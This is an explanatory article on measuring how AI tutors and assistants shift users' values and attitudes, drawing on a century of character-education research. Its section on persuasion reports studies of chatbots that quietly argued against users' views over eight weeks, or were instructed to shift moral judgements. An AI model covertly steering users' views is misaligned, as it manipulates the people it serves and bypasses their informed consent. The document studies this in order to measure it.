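# How to measure the effect of AI tutors and assistants on users' values and attitudes

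## What is being measured, and the basic ideas of measurement

AI tutors and assistants are conversational programs that explain, answer questions, comment on drafts and help people think through decisions. Schools and companies mostly judge them by what users learn or get done, but researchers have also begun to ask whether these conversations change what users care about, what they approve of and how they tend to act. For example, an exam can measure the algebra a pupil has learned after a year with an AI tutor, but not whether her patience with hard problems, her curiosity or her willingness to trust her own judgement has changed.

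### Knowledge, beliefs, attitudes, values, dispositions

| Term | Meaning | An item or observation for this pupil | Usual pace of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Facts she knows and skills she has | "Solve 3x + 5 = 20" | Within a lesson |
| Belief | Something she takes to be true, whether or not it is | "Some people just don't have a mathematical brain." How likely is this to be true, from 0 to 100? | Sometimes within one conversation |
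| Attitude | A favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a particular thing | "How much do you like or dislike algebra?" | Minutes to months |
| Value | A broad goal that she holds important across situations, ranked against other such goals | "Which matters more to you: finding things out for yourself, or doing better than others?" | Years |
| Disposition | A tendency to act in a certain way when the occasion arises | The tutor gives a wrong answer on purpose. Does she check it before she copies it down? | Months to years |

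"Curious" could belong in any of the last three rows. A curious pupil may like new topics, value discovery over comfort, or look things up without being told to. A tutor that answers every question immediately might make her like new topics more but look things up less, so a report that it made pupils "more curious" means little unless it specifies which of these increased.

Educators group most of this under affective outcomes, meaning results of teaching that concern feelings, attitudes, values or character rather than knowledge or skill. SERC's *What is the Affective Domain anyway?*, a guide for teachers, describes affective objectives as those that stress a feeling, an emotion or a degree of acceptance or rejection. The terms are used loosely. The OECD's *Attitudes and values for shaping a better future* lists "mindset", "soft skills", "character qualities" and "virtues" among the terms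 used for these outcomes in educational goals, and two studies of "character" may measure entirely different things.

In practice, the distinction between attitudes and values causes the most trouble. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, describe attitudes as likes and dislikes towards anything, from a mosquito to capitalism. Values are abstract and mostly positive. Nearly everyone approves of both honesty and success, but people differ in which they put first when the two conflict. That is why Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, makes relative importance part of the definition, and adds that people are rarely conscious of their values until two of them conflict. Inferring a value from an attitude is also risky, since a pupil may like algebra because she enjoys puzzles or because she expects it to make her rich. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value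 Orientations across Nations*, describes a well-known four-item survey that classifies people as materialists or postmaterialists by the goals they choose for their country. When researchers replaced the goal "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more during inflation, so the survey was partly measuring the state of the economy.

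Some evidence supports the rough paces in the table. In *Just the Facts* (2026), belief in conspiracy theories fell by 0.46 to 0.65 standard deviations after a dialogue with an AI, across three versions of the experiment (the standard deviation, or SD, is the typical spread of scores around their average). Values change far more slowly. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for twelve years and correlated each person's rank on a value at the start with their rank at the end. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept their rank, and 0 that the first ranking did not predict the second. The average was 0.44, and only 0.34 for the youngest generation. Results were similar for personality traits, which are closely related to dispositions. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*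 found average correlations of about 0.68 over three years and 0.56 over six. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* reports that a value is much more stable in people who consider it highly important than in people who care less about it, while traits show no such pattern. If so, an AI system's influence might show first in the values a user considers less important.

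Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, distinguish a person's lasting order of values, which shifts over years, from the priorities active during a particular judgement, which respond to whatever the person has just been reading or discussing. The same questionnaire picks up both, so a changed answer ten minutes after a conversation may reflect only a change in the active priorities.

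### From a quality to a score

Patience is a construct, a quality that researchers can't observe directly but infer from evidence such as a pupil's answers to a questionnaire or the minutes she spends on a hard problem before asking for a hint. The inference can be wrong because the score is mostly noise or because it reliably measures something other than patience.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than random error. If the variance of patience scores in a class (the SD squared) is 100, and 70 of that comes from real differences between pupils, the reliability is 0.70. Researchers often estimate it by testing the same people twice, before they have had time to change. Schwartz reports correlations of 0.62 to 0.88 between scores taken two to six weeks apart for the ten values in one of his questionnaires.

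Low reliability can make stable values look as if they have changed. In the Dutch study, the average correlation was 0.53 between the first two surveys, one year apart, and 0.44 over the whole twelve years. Random error would produce this pattern because it lowers the correlation almost entirely at the first repetition, whereas steady change in people's values would lower it gradually. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 gives about 0.83, a rough estimate of how well people kept their positions relative to one another over the remaining eleven years after correcting for error, assuming the error was about the same size each time. On this estimate, values look much more stable than the uncorrected 0.44 suggests.

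Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct for the intended use. Suppose pupils rate the statement "I keep going when work gets hard", and their ratings correlate 0.85 with the same ratings a month later, which is excellent reliability. If the ratings correlate only 0.10 with the time pupils spend on a puzzle that has no solution, but 0.50 with a measure of how much they want to please adults, the item reliably measures wanting to please more than persistence. Researchers in schools found such gaps between answers and conduct about a century ago. AI tutors may create them in a new way, because a tutor that praises a pupil's persistence every day may teach her to describe herself as persistent whether or not she keeps going when work gets hard.

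To compare results across different scales, researchers divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation (SD) to get an effect size, often written d. If pupils with a tutor average 53 on a patience scale, pupils without one average 50, and the SD is 10, then d is 0.30. Random measurement error shrinks d because it widens the spread of scores without moving the averages. On a scale with a reliability of 0.5, a true effect of 0.40 comes out at about 0.28.

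### Five links from a system's behaviour to a user's conduct

Any claim that an AI system influences its users has to establish five things:

1. The system behaves in a certain way. Researchers can test this with no users at all, by sending it a fixed set of messages and scoring the replies.
2. Users meet that behaviour. Records of real conversations are the natural evidence.
3. Users' answers change because of it. This takes an experiment with a comparison group.
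4. The change lasts. Someone has to go back and question the same people later.
5. Conduct changes too. For this, researchers need a record of what people did, and a statement of intention won't do.

Most of the literature covers one or two of these. Many audits have found that commercial language models favour the values of Western, educated and rich populations, but Rahman and colleagues point out that these findings describe outputs and don't show whether any user adopts those values. Simulated users, in which one language model plays the human, let researchers study long conversations that would be unsafe or slow to run with people, but they also provide evidence about systems rather than users. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Long-term Measurements* that simulations cannot reveal risks absent from the model's training data.

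Laboratory experiments guarantee exposure to a message, so it is easy to overlook whether users would receive that message in ordinary use. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, borrow from political science the distinction between receiving a message and accepting it, and count both steps when they compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, Velez and Nikolovski, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 participants that shows how much exposure can matter. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 SD, compared with 0.36 SD after a single openly persuasive conversation. In a bell-shaped distribution,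 a shift of 0.36 SD moves the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 64th, and a shift of 0.034 SD moves them to the 51st.

The small figure is an average over everyone who had the altered chatbot, including anyone who never raised the topic. If only one user in ten raised it, a shift of 0.34 SD in those users and no shift in the rest would produce the same average. The average is therefore the right measure of the system's effect on everyone who uses it, but not of its effect on users who discuss the policy with it.

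Conversation records show users' actual exposure to AI, but they are weak evidence of changes inside the user. The instructions for classifying conversations in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) do not allow talk of future plans or general moral confusion to count as evidence that an AI has distorted someone's value judgements. The user must explicitly express regret or conflict and link it to the AI. This rule reduces false positives but misses users who changed and never mentioned it. Mitchell and colleagues note more generally that a user's silence about a psychological state does not prove its absence.

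Results on how long the effects last vary widely. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect of a political conversation remained after a month. Rahman and colleagues report that in Teng and colleagues' *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), five-minute chats with a bot instructed to shift moral judgements changed them for two weeks. In Rahman and colleagues' own study, the effect on value priorities had shrunk to nearly zero one task later. The first two studies used systems meant to persuade and the third did not, which may explain the difference, though the studies also measured different things.

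The link in the chain that fails most often is the one to conduct. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models urged a total of 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The paper also tests whether the versions of the conversation that changed attitudes most produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. With only 15 data points, the first result is still compatible with a true correlation of around 0.5. Attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already had. So conduct can change where attitudes barely do, and a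 study with only a questionnaire would have missed those signers. Likewise, a pupil who already thought that checking answers was a good idea may start doing it.

### Influence as a comparison

A tutor's influence on a pupil is the difference between what happened to her and what would have happened without the tutor. Nobody can observe the second outcome. Mitchell and colleagues recommend treating the model as an intervention on people, much as medicine treats a drug, which means using other people without the tutor to estimate that outcome.

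Measuring a pupil in September and again in June doesn't isolate the AI tutor's effect, because children's values also change as they grow up. If her patience score rises from 50 to 56, some or all of the rise may come from being nine months older. In *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom*, the importance that pupils in the first years of school gave to self-enhancement (power and achievement) fell from −0.38 to −0.79 over four rounds of measurement, where 0 is the child's average across all values. With an SD of 0.68 at the start, that is a drop of 0.6 SD. Adults change too. The medical students in the study above rose by 0.72 SD in agreeableness over six years of training, a larger change than the AI conversations described here produced in people's attitudes.

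Events such as a new teacher or a death in the family can do the same thing, as inflation did to the survey of materialism. Selection can too. Suppose a school gives the tutor to the pupils who score lowest on patience, around 35 on a scale with an average of 50 and a reliability of 0.7. Some of them scored low by chance, so the group will average about 39.5 next time even if nobody does anything. This regression to the mean makes programmes for pupils in difficulty look more effective than they are. Familiarity can also change answers. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) found their chatbot more competent and felt closer to it with each session in every experimental condition, so the rise alone is not evidence of an effect of any particular version of the chatbot.

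The remedy is a control condition, which is whatever the comparison group receives. The estimate then becomes the change in one group minus the change in the other:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{tutor}_{\text{June}} - \text{tutor}_{\text{Sept}}) - (\text{control}_{\text{June}} - \text{control}_{\text{Sept}})$$

If similar pupils without the tutor went from 50 to 54, the tutor accounts for two points of the six-point rise, or 0.2 SD. Rahman and colleagues use this formula. Their 200 participants advised strangers on real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with a chatbot, while the control group read a fixed AI-written text about it. The chatbot groups moved towards personal over social values by 0.37 to 0.51 SD relative to the control group. This estimates what conversation adds to reading. Measuring the effect of AI against no AI would require a control group that used no AI-written text.

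The comparison in that example depends on the pupils being similar, and families who buy a tutor differ from families who don't in ways no questionnaire fully covers. Random assignment lets chance decide who gets the tutor, so the groups differ at the start only by luck, and statisticians can calculate how large those differences are likely to be. With 100 pupils in each group and an SD of 10, the average starting scores will be more than about 2.8 points apart one time in twenty, so a two-point difference at the end of the study could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 pupils in each group, the 2.8 points falls to about 0.9.

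### Intended, unintended and covert influence

Some products are designed to influence users' values or attitudes. For example, a company may build a tutor to make pupils more persistent, and tell pupils and their parents that this is the aim. The researcher then knows which outcome to measure, but should also measure related ones, since a pupil who becomes more persistent may also become less willing to ask for help.

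When influence is unintended, the designers' aims don't show evaluators what to measure. Rahman and colleagues told their chatbots not to advocate values, recommend an action or settle the dilemma, but participants' priorities still shifted, in a direction nobody had chosen. Evaluators who looked only for the effects the designers intended would have had no reason to measure values.

Covert persuasion is deliberate influence that the persuader hides. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. A hidden persuader may still offer good reasons, so covert influence is not always manipulation. Hiding the aim does not necessarily make persuasion weaker or stronger. The difference between the covert (0.034 SD) and open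 (0.36 SD) conversations in Kalla's experiment does not isolate the effect of concealment, because only the open conversation guaranteed that the topic came up. In *Just the Facts*, where every participant had the conversation, telling people beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect.

Asking users whether a system has influenced them is a poor test in any of these cases. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the chatbot's intelligence, likeability and trustworthiness after their conversations, but the ratings did not predict whose priorities had changed.

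## What schools learned from a century of measuring character and attitudes

By the 1920s, American educators could test the intelligence of a whole class at once, and some wanted to test character the same way. Within a few years they had run into many of the problems that anyone now faces in measuring how an AI tutor affects its pupils' attitudes.

### Detroit, 1925

*Character Education in Detroit* (Detroit Public Schools, 1927) describes a trial of character lessons in the spring of 1925, involving 28 fourth-grade classes with pupils of about ten. Nine classes followed the Five-Point Plan, a packaged programme in which pupils joined a club called Uncle Sam's Boys and Girls, wore its badge and discussed a morality code for ten minutes a day. Ten classes followed the Detroit Plan, in which teachers devised their own lessons with a supervisor's help. Both programmes took 50 minutes a week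 out of reading time. The other nine classes were controls and had ordinary lessons.

H. J. Baker, the district's clinical psychologist, wrote a questionnaire called "The Things I Do" to measure the results. It had 75 scored questions with three answers each. Under "In giving", for example, a pupil chose between "I give gladly", "I give, if asked to" and "I will not give". Some fifty adults, mostly school supervisors, had ranked the answers. Each answer earned three, two or one points, so totals ran from 75 to 225.

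| Group | Median, first test | Median, final test | Change | Correlation between the two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-Point Plan | 195 | 204 | +9 | 0.69 |
| Detroit Plan | 193 | 194 | +1 | 0.44 |
| Control | 199 | 195 | −4 | 0.75 |
| Four extra classes, no programme | 193 | 202 | +9 | 0.12 |

Some members of the committee in charge suspected that pupils were reporting what they knew they ought to do, so they added the four classes in the last row, which had no character lessons. About ten days after the first test, these pupils took it again, this time marking the right thing to do. Their median was 219 out of 225, so these ten-year-olds already knew nearly all the approved answers. When they described their own conduct again at the end of the term, their median had risen by nine points, which meant that a single sitting spent thinking about the right answers had raised scores as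 much as a whole term of the better programme.

That doesn't prove that the Five-Point Plan failed. It does mean that a nine-point gain on this test is no evidence that it worked.

The committee also took a low correlation between the two tests as a sign that pupils had changed, and so ranked the Detroit Plan first, although its median had barely moved. But careless answers lower the correlation too, as does a change in how pupils understand the questions, which researchers now call response shift. Some Detroit teachers thought their pupils had changed in a similar way by learning to judge themselves more accurately, in which case good teaching could lower a pupil's score.

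There was little evidence from outside the test. Three teachers rated their own pupils on the test's items, and the correlations with the pupils' answers ranged from 0.01 to 0.39. Of ten pupils whose scores had risen by thirty points or more, teachers said that three had greatly improved, three had underrated themselves the first time, and four had become egotistical "as a result of character training". The following autumn, only five of the fifteen teachers who replied had seen appreciably more growth in the classes with special lessons, but nine thought the time worthwhile. Schools that survey teachers about a new AI tutor should similarly expect more of them to like it than to have seen it change their pupils.

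### Watching what children did

The obvious remedy was to observe children's conduct instead of asking them about it. Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, and the psychologist Mark May did this from 1924 to 1929 at Columbia University's Teachers College, in a project called the Character Education Inquiry. The main study of deceit alone covered 10,865 pupils, who each spent about four hours on the tests.

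*Character Education in the United States* (Fairchild, 2006) describes how the tests worked. In the most useful one, pupils took a vocabulary test, and the researchers secretly copied the papers before returning them with an answer key for the pupils to mark themselves. The researchers counted any changed answer as cheating. Another test asked children to solve a puzzle with their eyes shut. A child would succeed three times in a row by chance only once in 4,096 attempts, so one who managed it had almost certainly peeped. To test for stealing, the researchers gave each pupil a box of puzzles that also contained a dime, and used a numbering system to record which boxes came back without it. To measure generosity, they gave each child a case of ten pencils, rulers and similar things, then invited the class to put some of them into an envelope for children who had none. To measure self-control,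 they put a small locked safe holding a penny on each desk, told the pupils to leave it alone until later, and checked the dial six times.

Hartshorne and May listed ten requirements for character tests, including that a test should resemble ordinary life, should not arouse suspicion and should not tempt a child more than ordinary life does. They admitted that no technique met all ten. They also found that observed behaviour was not always easier to interpret than a questionnaire. To catch pupils copying from their neighbours, they handed out two slightly different versions of an examination, but they abandoned the method because the results were too ambiguous to score.

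The Inquiry's best-known result, reported in its first volume, *Studies in Deceit* (1928), is that children's honesty on one test only weakly predicted their honesty on another. The correlation between tests averaged about 0.23. It was higher when two situations were much alike, such as two written tests with answer keys, and lower when they differed, as classroom cheating differs from taking money. At the average correlation, a child's conduct on one test accounted for roughly five per cent (0.23 squared) of the variation in another. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was not a general trait, and that what a child did depended mostly on the situation and on what the child had learned in similar ones. They called this the doctrine of specificity.

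They also found almost no relation between a child's knowledge of right and wrong and her conduct, although classes with higher standards tended to behave better. The knowledge tests may partly explain why the relation was so weak. *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (Hartshorne and May, 1927) describes how the two investigators chose the correct answers. For a list of 100 statements about causes and effects, they asked a class of sixty graduate students and accepted any answer on which at least three-quarters agreed, which settled 77 items. They reviewed the other 23 themselves and overruled the majority where they thought it was ignorant or conventional. On a list of duties, they overruled about twenty of the students' verdicts. Most of the class thought that praying daily was a child's duty, but a child got full marks for answering that it was not. A "moral knowledge" score therefore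 partly measured agreement with two liberal professors in New York, who admitted that they had no better standard. Anyone who scores the values of a chatbot or its users against an answer key faces the same difficulty.

The behavioural tests were also biased. Children from poorer homes did worse on honesty, perhaps partly because a dime tempts a poor child more than a rich one. Hartshorne and May noticed this problem with the pencil cases and worked out new values for the contents in each community.

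The Inquiry's findings about character lessons are often overstated. Children in clubs that claimed to teach honesty cheated about as much as other children, and Hartshorne and May wrote that urging honesty on pupils had "no necessary relation to the control of conduct". They thought prevailing methods probably did little good and might do some harm. But these conclusions rest mainly on comparisons between children who happened to have had different experiences, and the investigators said they had run no conclusive experiments on teaching methods. In the same kind of comparison, Sunday school pupils behaved better than others, which could easily reflect the sort of family that sent them. Accounts of the Inquiry also tend to omit its finding that suitable teaching could make pupils more helpful to each other, at least temporarily.

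Many educators nevertheless took the Inquiry as conclusive evidence against character education. Fairchild counted entries under "character education" in an index of education journals and found 442 for 1931 to 1935, 176 for the next five years and 112 for the five after that. He does not claim that the Inquiry caused the fall, and classroom practice seems to have changed less than the journals did.

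### Is there a general factor after all?

Julius Maller, who had worked on the Inquiry, soon questioned the doctrine of specificity. Maller (1934), in *General and Specific Factors in Character*, applied a method that the psychologist Charles Spearman had devised for intelligence tests. Suppose that a single underlying quality is the only thing that four tests share. Each correlation is then the product of two numbers that express how strongly the two tests depend on that quality, and it follows that

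$$r_{12}\,r_{34} - r_{13}\,r_{24} = 0$$

If the four tests correlate 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 with the quality, the correlations on each side are 0.30 and 0.20, and both products are 0.06. No two tests correlate above 0.30, yet one quality explains all the correlations between them, so weak correlations can't by themselves rule out a general trait. Maller found signs of such a common factor in the tests of honesty, cooperation and self-control. He interpreted it as a readiness to give up a small gain now for a larger one later.

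In *Generality of honesty reconsidered* (1963), Roger Burton reanalyzed the Inquiry's figures, dropping the tests whose reliability was below 0.70. He found evidence of a modest general tendency to resist temptation in the remaining tests.

Both arguments depend on the arithmetic of averaging. A single test of honesty is mostly about its own peculiarities, such as whether the child likes vocabulary or needs a dime. These cancel out across many tests, while anything the tests share accumulates. If *k* tests have an average correlation of *r* with one another, the reliability of their total as a measure of the shared quality is

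$$\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

If tests correlate with each other at *r* = 0.23, a single test has a reliability of 0.23, the total of five tests has a reliability of 0.60, and the total of ten has a reliability of 0.75. *Behavioral Development and Construct Validity* (Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley, 1983) showed this effect in the Inquiry's data on generosity. Any two behavioural tests correlated at about 0.20, but the total of five correlated at 0.61 with the child's reputation among teachers and classmates.

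Hartshorne and May were right that nobody can predict from a child's response to one temptation how the child will respond to another, although children do differ in their average conduct over many, as their critics argued. If an evaluation of an AI tutor uses only one behavioural task, such as whether pupils catch a planted error, it can compare the averages of large groups on that task. It provides little evidence about any one pupil's disposition, and an effect on the task may not extend to other situations.

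### Aims that few schools tested

In 1964, David Krathwohl, Benjamin Bloom and Bertram Masia tried to make affective aims as definite as academic ones. Bloom had led an earlier and very successful classification of intellectual objectives, from recalling facts to evaluating arguments. Its sequel, *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives, Handbook II*, arranges affective objectives by how far a pupil has made something her own. Take the aim that pupils should check claims before accepting them:

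1. Receiving: she pays attention when a teacher shows that a source is wrong.
2. Responding: she checks a source when told to, and later does so willingly.
3. Valuing: she thinks that checking matters and does it without a prompt.
4. Organisation: she works out how checking fits with other things she values, such as speed or loyalty to a friend who made the claim.
5. Characterisation: she checks so consistently that people who know her would mention it in describing her.

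The scheme is still useful because evaluators who apply it must say what "more critical" would look like and how much of it a programme is supposed to produce. Agreeing with a questionnaire item such as "I think it is important to check facts" is evidence of the third level at most, and only if the pupil means it. The scheme is weaker as a theory of development, since a pupil may check facts out of habit because a teacher insisted, without ever coming to value doing so.

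Schools found such aims easier to state than to test. Krathwohl and his colleagues report in the handbook that university courses began with as many affective aims as intellectual ones, but that the affective aims disappeared from both the examinations and the course descriptions within ten or twenty years. Teachers were reluctant to grade students' values, which they regarded as private, and worried that doing so would amount to indoctrination. They also believed that changes in values took too long to show up within a course. Moreover, once a grade depends on an attitude, sensible students will profess it whether or not they hold it, which even ten-year-olds like the Detroit pupils could have done.

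### Scoring the reasons instead of the answers

Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist who began this work in Chicago in the 1950s, designed his moral judgement interview to avoid the problem of approved answers by presenting dilemmas in which either choice is defensible. In the most famous one, a man named Heinz cannot afford the drug that would save his dying wife and must decide whether to steal it. The interviewer asks what Heinz should do and then keeps asking why. Scorers ignore the choice and classify the reasons into six stages, from avoiding punishment, through winning approval and upholding the law, to following principles even when they conflict with the law. Someone who says Heinz should steal the drug because his wife would otherwise be angry scores lower than someone who says he should not because property rights protect everyone.

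Kohlberg's moral judgment interview takes a long time, and scoring it takes training. Kohlberg followed a group of boys into adulthood, and in the late 1960s some of them appeared to slip back several stages at university, which his theory did not allow. He and his colleagues responded by rewriting the scoring rules, and under the new rules few people went backwards. They had reasons for the revision, but it made the steady upward sequence less independent as evidence for the theory, because they had changed the rules after seeing results that contradicted it.

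In the 1970s, James Rest turned Kohlberg's interview into a questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test. People read six dilemmas, rate twelve considerations for each and rank the four that matter most. The main score, P, is the percentage of the ranking weight that goes to considerations from Kohlberg's two highest stages. Rest added some lofty but meaningless statements to catch respondents who pick whatever sounds impressive. *Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma, 1985) pooled 55 studies and found that programmes built on discussing dilemmas raised scores by about 0.4 SD.

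Critics have disputed what those scores mean. Emler, Renwick and Malone (1983), in *The Relationship Between Moral Reasoning and Political Orientation*, found that left-wing students in Edinburgh had higher P scores than right-wing ones. When they asked students to retake the test as a radical would, the right-wing students' scores rose sharply. Those students evidently already understood the "higher" reasoning but preferred something else, which looks more like a political difference than a developmental one. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995) argued that gifted teenagers scored well on the test because of their verbal ability. Rest's group replied in 1999 that P scores still predicted other things after controlling for verbal ability and politics. That seems a fair defence of the claim that the test measures something beyond these two, but it doesn't show how much of a rise in scores after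 a course reflects that additional factor, which an evaluation would need to know to interpret the rise.

A pupil who has discussed dilemmas with a fluent AI for a year will have read many principled-sounding considerations and may recognise more of them on a test, but that would not show that she acts on them. *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (Blasi, 1980) reviewed the research on moral reasoning and conduct and found that most studies showed a relation, though its strength depended a good deal on the kind of conduct.

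### Random assignment on a large scale

The work described so far did not settle whether programmes change pupils, because hardly any of it used random assignment. The US Department of Education funded a randomised trial that ran from 2004 to 2007. Seven research teams each randomly assigned between 10 and 18 primary schools either to a character programme or to their usual practice. The combined study followed about 6,600 pupils in 84 schools from third to fifth grade, using the same measures in every school. Pupils, parents and teachers answered questions about behaviour, social and emotional development, academic work and school climate. The seven programmes included widely used packages such as Positive Action, Second Step and PATHS (Sparks, 2010, *Study Finds Few Benefits in Character Education*).

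For the most part, the programmes improved neither behaviour nor academic performance. The final report, the Social and Character Development Research Consortium's *Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development* (2010), also recorded what the schools had done, which makes the result harder to interpret. According to a summary from the Institute of Education Sciences (2010), which ran the study, the programmes did increase the number of classroom activities meant to build character. But the control schools also carried out many such activities as standard practice, though fewer than the programme schools. An investigator at the Buffalo site told On Board, the school boards' newspaper, that the city's schools shared common strategies whether or not they were in the study (*Study questions effectiveness of character education*, 2010).

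A comparison like this measures only the effect of the extra activity in the programme schools. If a full programme would improve behaviour by 0.20 SD in a school with no similar activity, and the control schools already do 60 per cent as much, the trial should find a difference of about 0.08 SD, assuming benefits rise in proportion to activity. As more pupils in control groups use assistants of their own, studies of AI tutors will have the same problem.

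The British MYRIAD (My Resilience in Adolescence) trial dealt with this better, by testing only whether a programme improved on good existing practice. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training* (Kuyken, Ball and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 8,376 pupils, mostly aged 11 to 13, in 84 secondary schools. Teachers in half of the schools received training and then taught ten lessons of mindfulness, the skill of attending to one's thoughts and feelings calmly and with curiosity. The other schools continued with their normal social and emotional teaching. One year on, the differences were 0.005 standard deviations (SD) for risk of depression, 0.02 SD for emotional and behavioural difficulties and 0.02 SD for well-being. The first two favour normal teaching, since higher scores on those measures are worse, but all three are close to zero. The 95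 per cent confidence intervals stay within 0.07 SD of zero, so the trial rules out a benefit of even 0.1 SD.

The third large trial had a more encouraging result. Yeager and colleagues (2019), in *A national experiment reveals where a growth mindset improves achievement*, tested two online sessions of about 25 minutes each, which taught that people can develop their intellectual abilities. A computer randomly assigned about 12,000 individual ninth-graders in 65 American schools to these sessions or to similar ones about the brain that left out this message. Among pupils with below-average grades, the sessions reduced belief in fixed ability by 0.33 SD, close to the effect of the single open conversation with a persuasive chatbot in Kalla's experiment. By the end of the school year, these pupils' grades were 0.10 points (0.11 SD) higher than the control group's.

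A gain of a tenth of a grade point is small, but it took less than an hour of each pupil's time. It was measured from school records, where knowing the approved answer doesn't help. The effect also varied between schools. To measure local norms, the researchers let pupils choose easy or hard problems for their own mathematics worksheet. Grades rose more in schools where pupils tended to choose hard ones. Ninety years earlier, Hartshorne and May had also found that a class's standards mattered more than what an individual child knew.

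This evidence does not settle the case for the growth mindset. Foliano and colleagues (2019) evaluated *Changing Mindsets*, a programme that teachers delivered to ten- and eleven-year-olds in about a hundred schools in England. They found no gain in attainment, though many teachers in the comparison schools were already using growth mindset ideas.

### Where schooling did change attitudes

Two studies give good evidence that schools can shift attitudes or character at least somewhat, although the results of the character programmes alone might suggest they can't.

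In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied a reform of Chinese high-school textbooks that the government intended to influence pupils' political views. Provinces introduced the new books in different years between 2004 and 2010, so pupils who started high school in the same year got the new politics textbook in some provinces and the old one in others. The researchers surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University and compared cohorts just before and just after the change, using the differences between provinces to remove any trend that affected everyone. Students who had studied the new books trusted government officials more, thought China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. The books had little effect on views about the environment and ethnic minorities, which the government had also wanted to change.

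The respondents were adults who had already left school, so the shift had lasted. But they were among the best examinees in China and had studied those textbooks for a high-stakes entrance examination, so they may have absorbed more of the content than other pupils did. Some may also have been repeating answers they had learned to give, although the textbooks shifted attitudes on some topics and not others, which makes this somewhat less likely.

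Jackson, Porter and colleagues (2020), in *School Effects on Socioemotional Development, School-Based Arrests, and Educational Attainment*, studied whole schools instead of lessons. Pupils in Chicago's public high schools answer yearly surveys about their relationships, their sense of belonging and how hard they work. For each school, the researchers estimated how much its pupils' answers improved beyond what their earlier answers, test scores and backgrounds predicted. Schools that did well on this measure also had fewer arrests on school premises, and more of their pupils graduated and went to college, after allowing for the school's effect on test scores. A school's effect on the survey answers predicted these outcomes better than its effect on test scores did.

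These pupils were not assigned to schools by lottery, so existing differences between the pupils at each school may explain part of the result. Comparing self-reports across schools also risks reference bias, because a demanding school can teach pupils to judge themselves more strictly. But that bias would make good schools look worse, and bias in questionnaire answers can't explain the graduation results.

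Nobody has tested competing explanations for why the Chinese reform and the Chicago schools succeeded where packaged programmes mostly failed. Both involved years of exposure, compared with ten lessons in MYRIAD. The Chinese reform also targeted attitudes to particular things, which the previous section described as easier to change than values or dispositions, and the survey measured those same attitudes. In Chicago, the influence came from everything a school does. An AI tutor could resemble either kind of case. A module on perseverance that a company adds to its product is like a character programme, while an assistant that a pupil consults every evening for three years is closer to a textbook or a school.

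### Three readings of a null result

When a trial finds no difference, the programme may have done nothing. It may instead have changed pupils in a way that the measure could not register, or the pupils may never really have received it. These readings lead to different decisions, and the average difference between the groups is the same under each. (A study may also simply be too small, a matter of statistical power that a later section covers.)

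It is easier to judge a measure if we know whether scores changed for reasons other than the programme. In MYRIAD, average scores on the depression questionnaire rose in both groups from about 13.5 at the start to about 17 at the one-year follow-up, roughly a third of a standard deviation, so the questionnaire could evidently register change in these pupils. A measure on which nearly everyone already has the top score has little room to show improvement. If pupils in Detroit had been asked only what they ought to do, even an excellent programme could have raised the median by no more than six points.

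A second measure closer to what the programme teaches is also informative. One of the seven programmes in the federal evaluation, the 4Rs, combined reading lessons with practice in resolving conflicts. Jones, Brown and Aber (2011) ran the trial of it in 18 New York schools and reported that after two years children were less inclined to assume hostile intent in others and proposed less aggressive ways to settle disputes. Broad scales averaged over seven programmes could easily miss these changes. But a measure very close to the lessons may show only that pupils remember them.

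Studies need to record what was delivered to both groups. MYRIAD's records are unusually good. Pupils attended 9 of the 10 lessons on average, and observers judged that teachers covered 83 per cent of the curriculum, which is proper delivery by the usual standards. But people learn mindfulness by practising, and pupils rated their practice at home at 1.2 on a scale from 0 (never) to 5 (almost every day), falling to 0.8 afterwards. Montero-Marin, Allwood and colleagues (2022), in *School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence*, found that the lessons had hardly changed pupils' mindfulness skills. Pupils in either group whose skills improved tended to have better mental health a year later, although both measures were self-reports and a happier child may score better on each.

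The lessons took place, but pupils did not develop the skill, so it remains unclear whether the skill would protect them from depression if someone found a way to teach it. In the growth mindset trial, the targeted belief did change, and it changed before the grades did.

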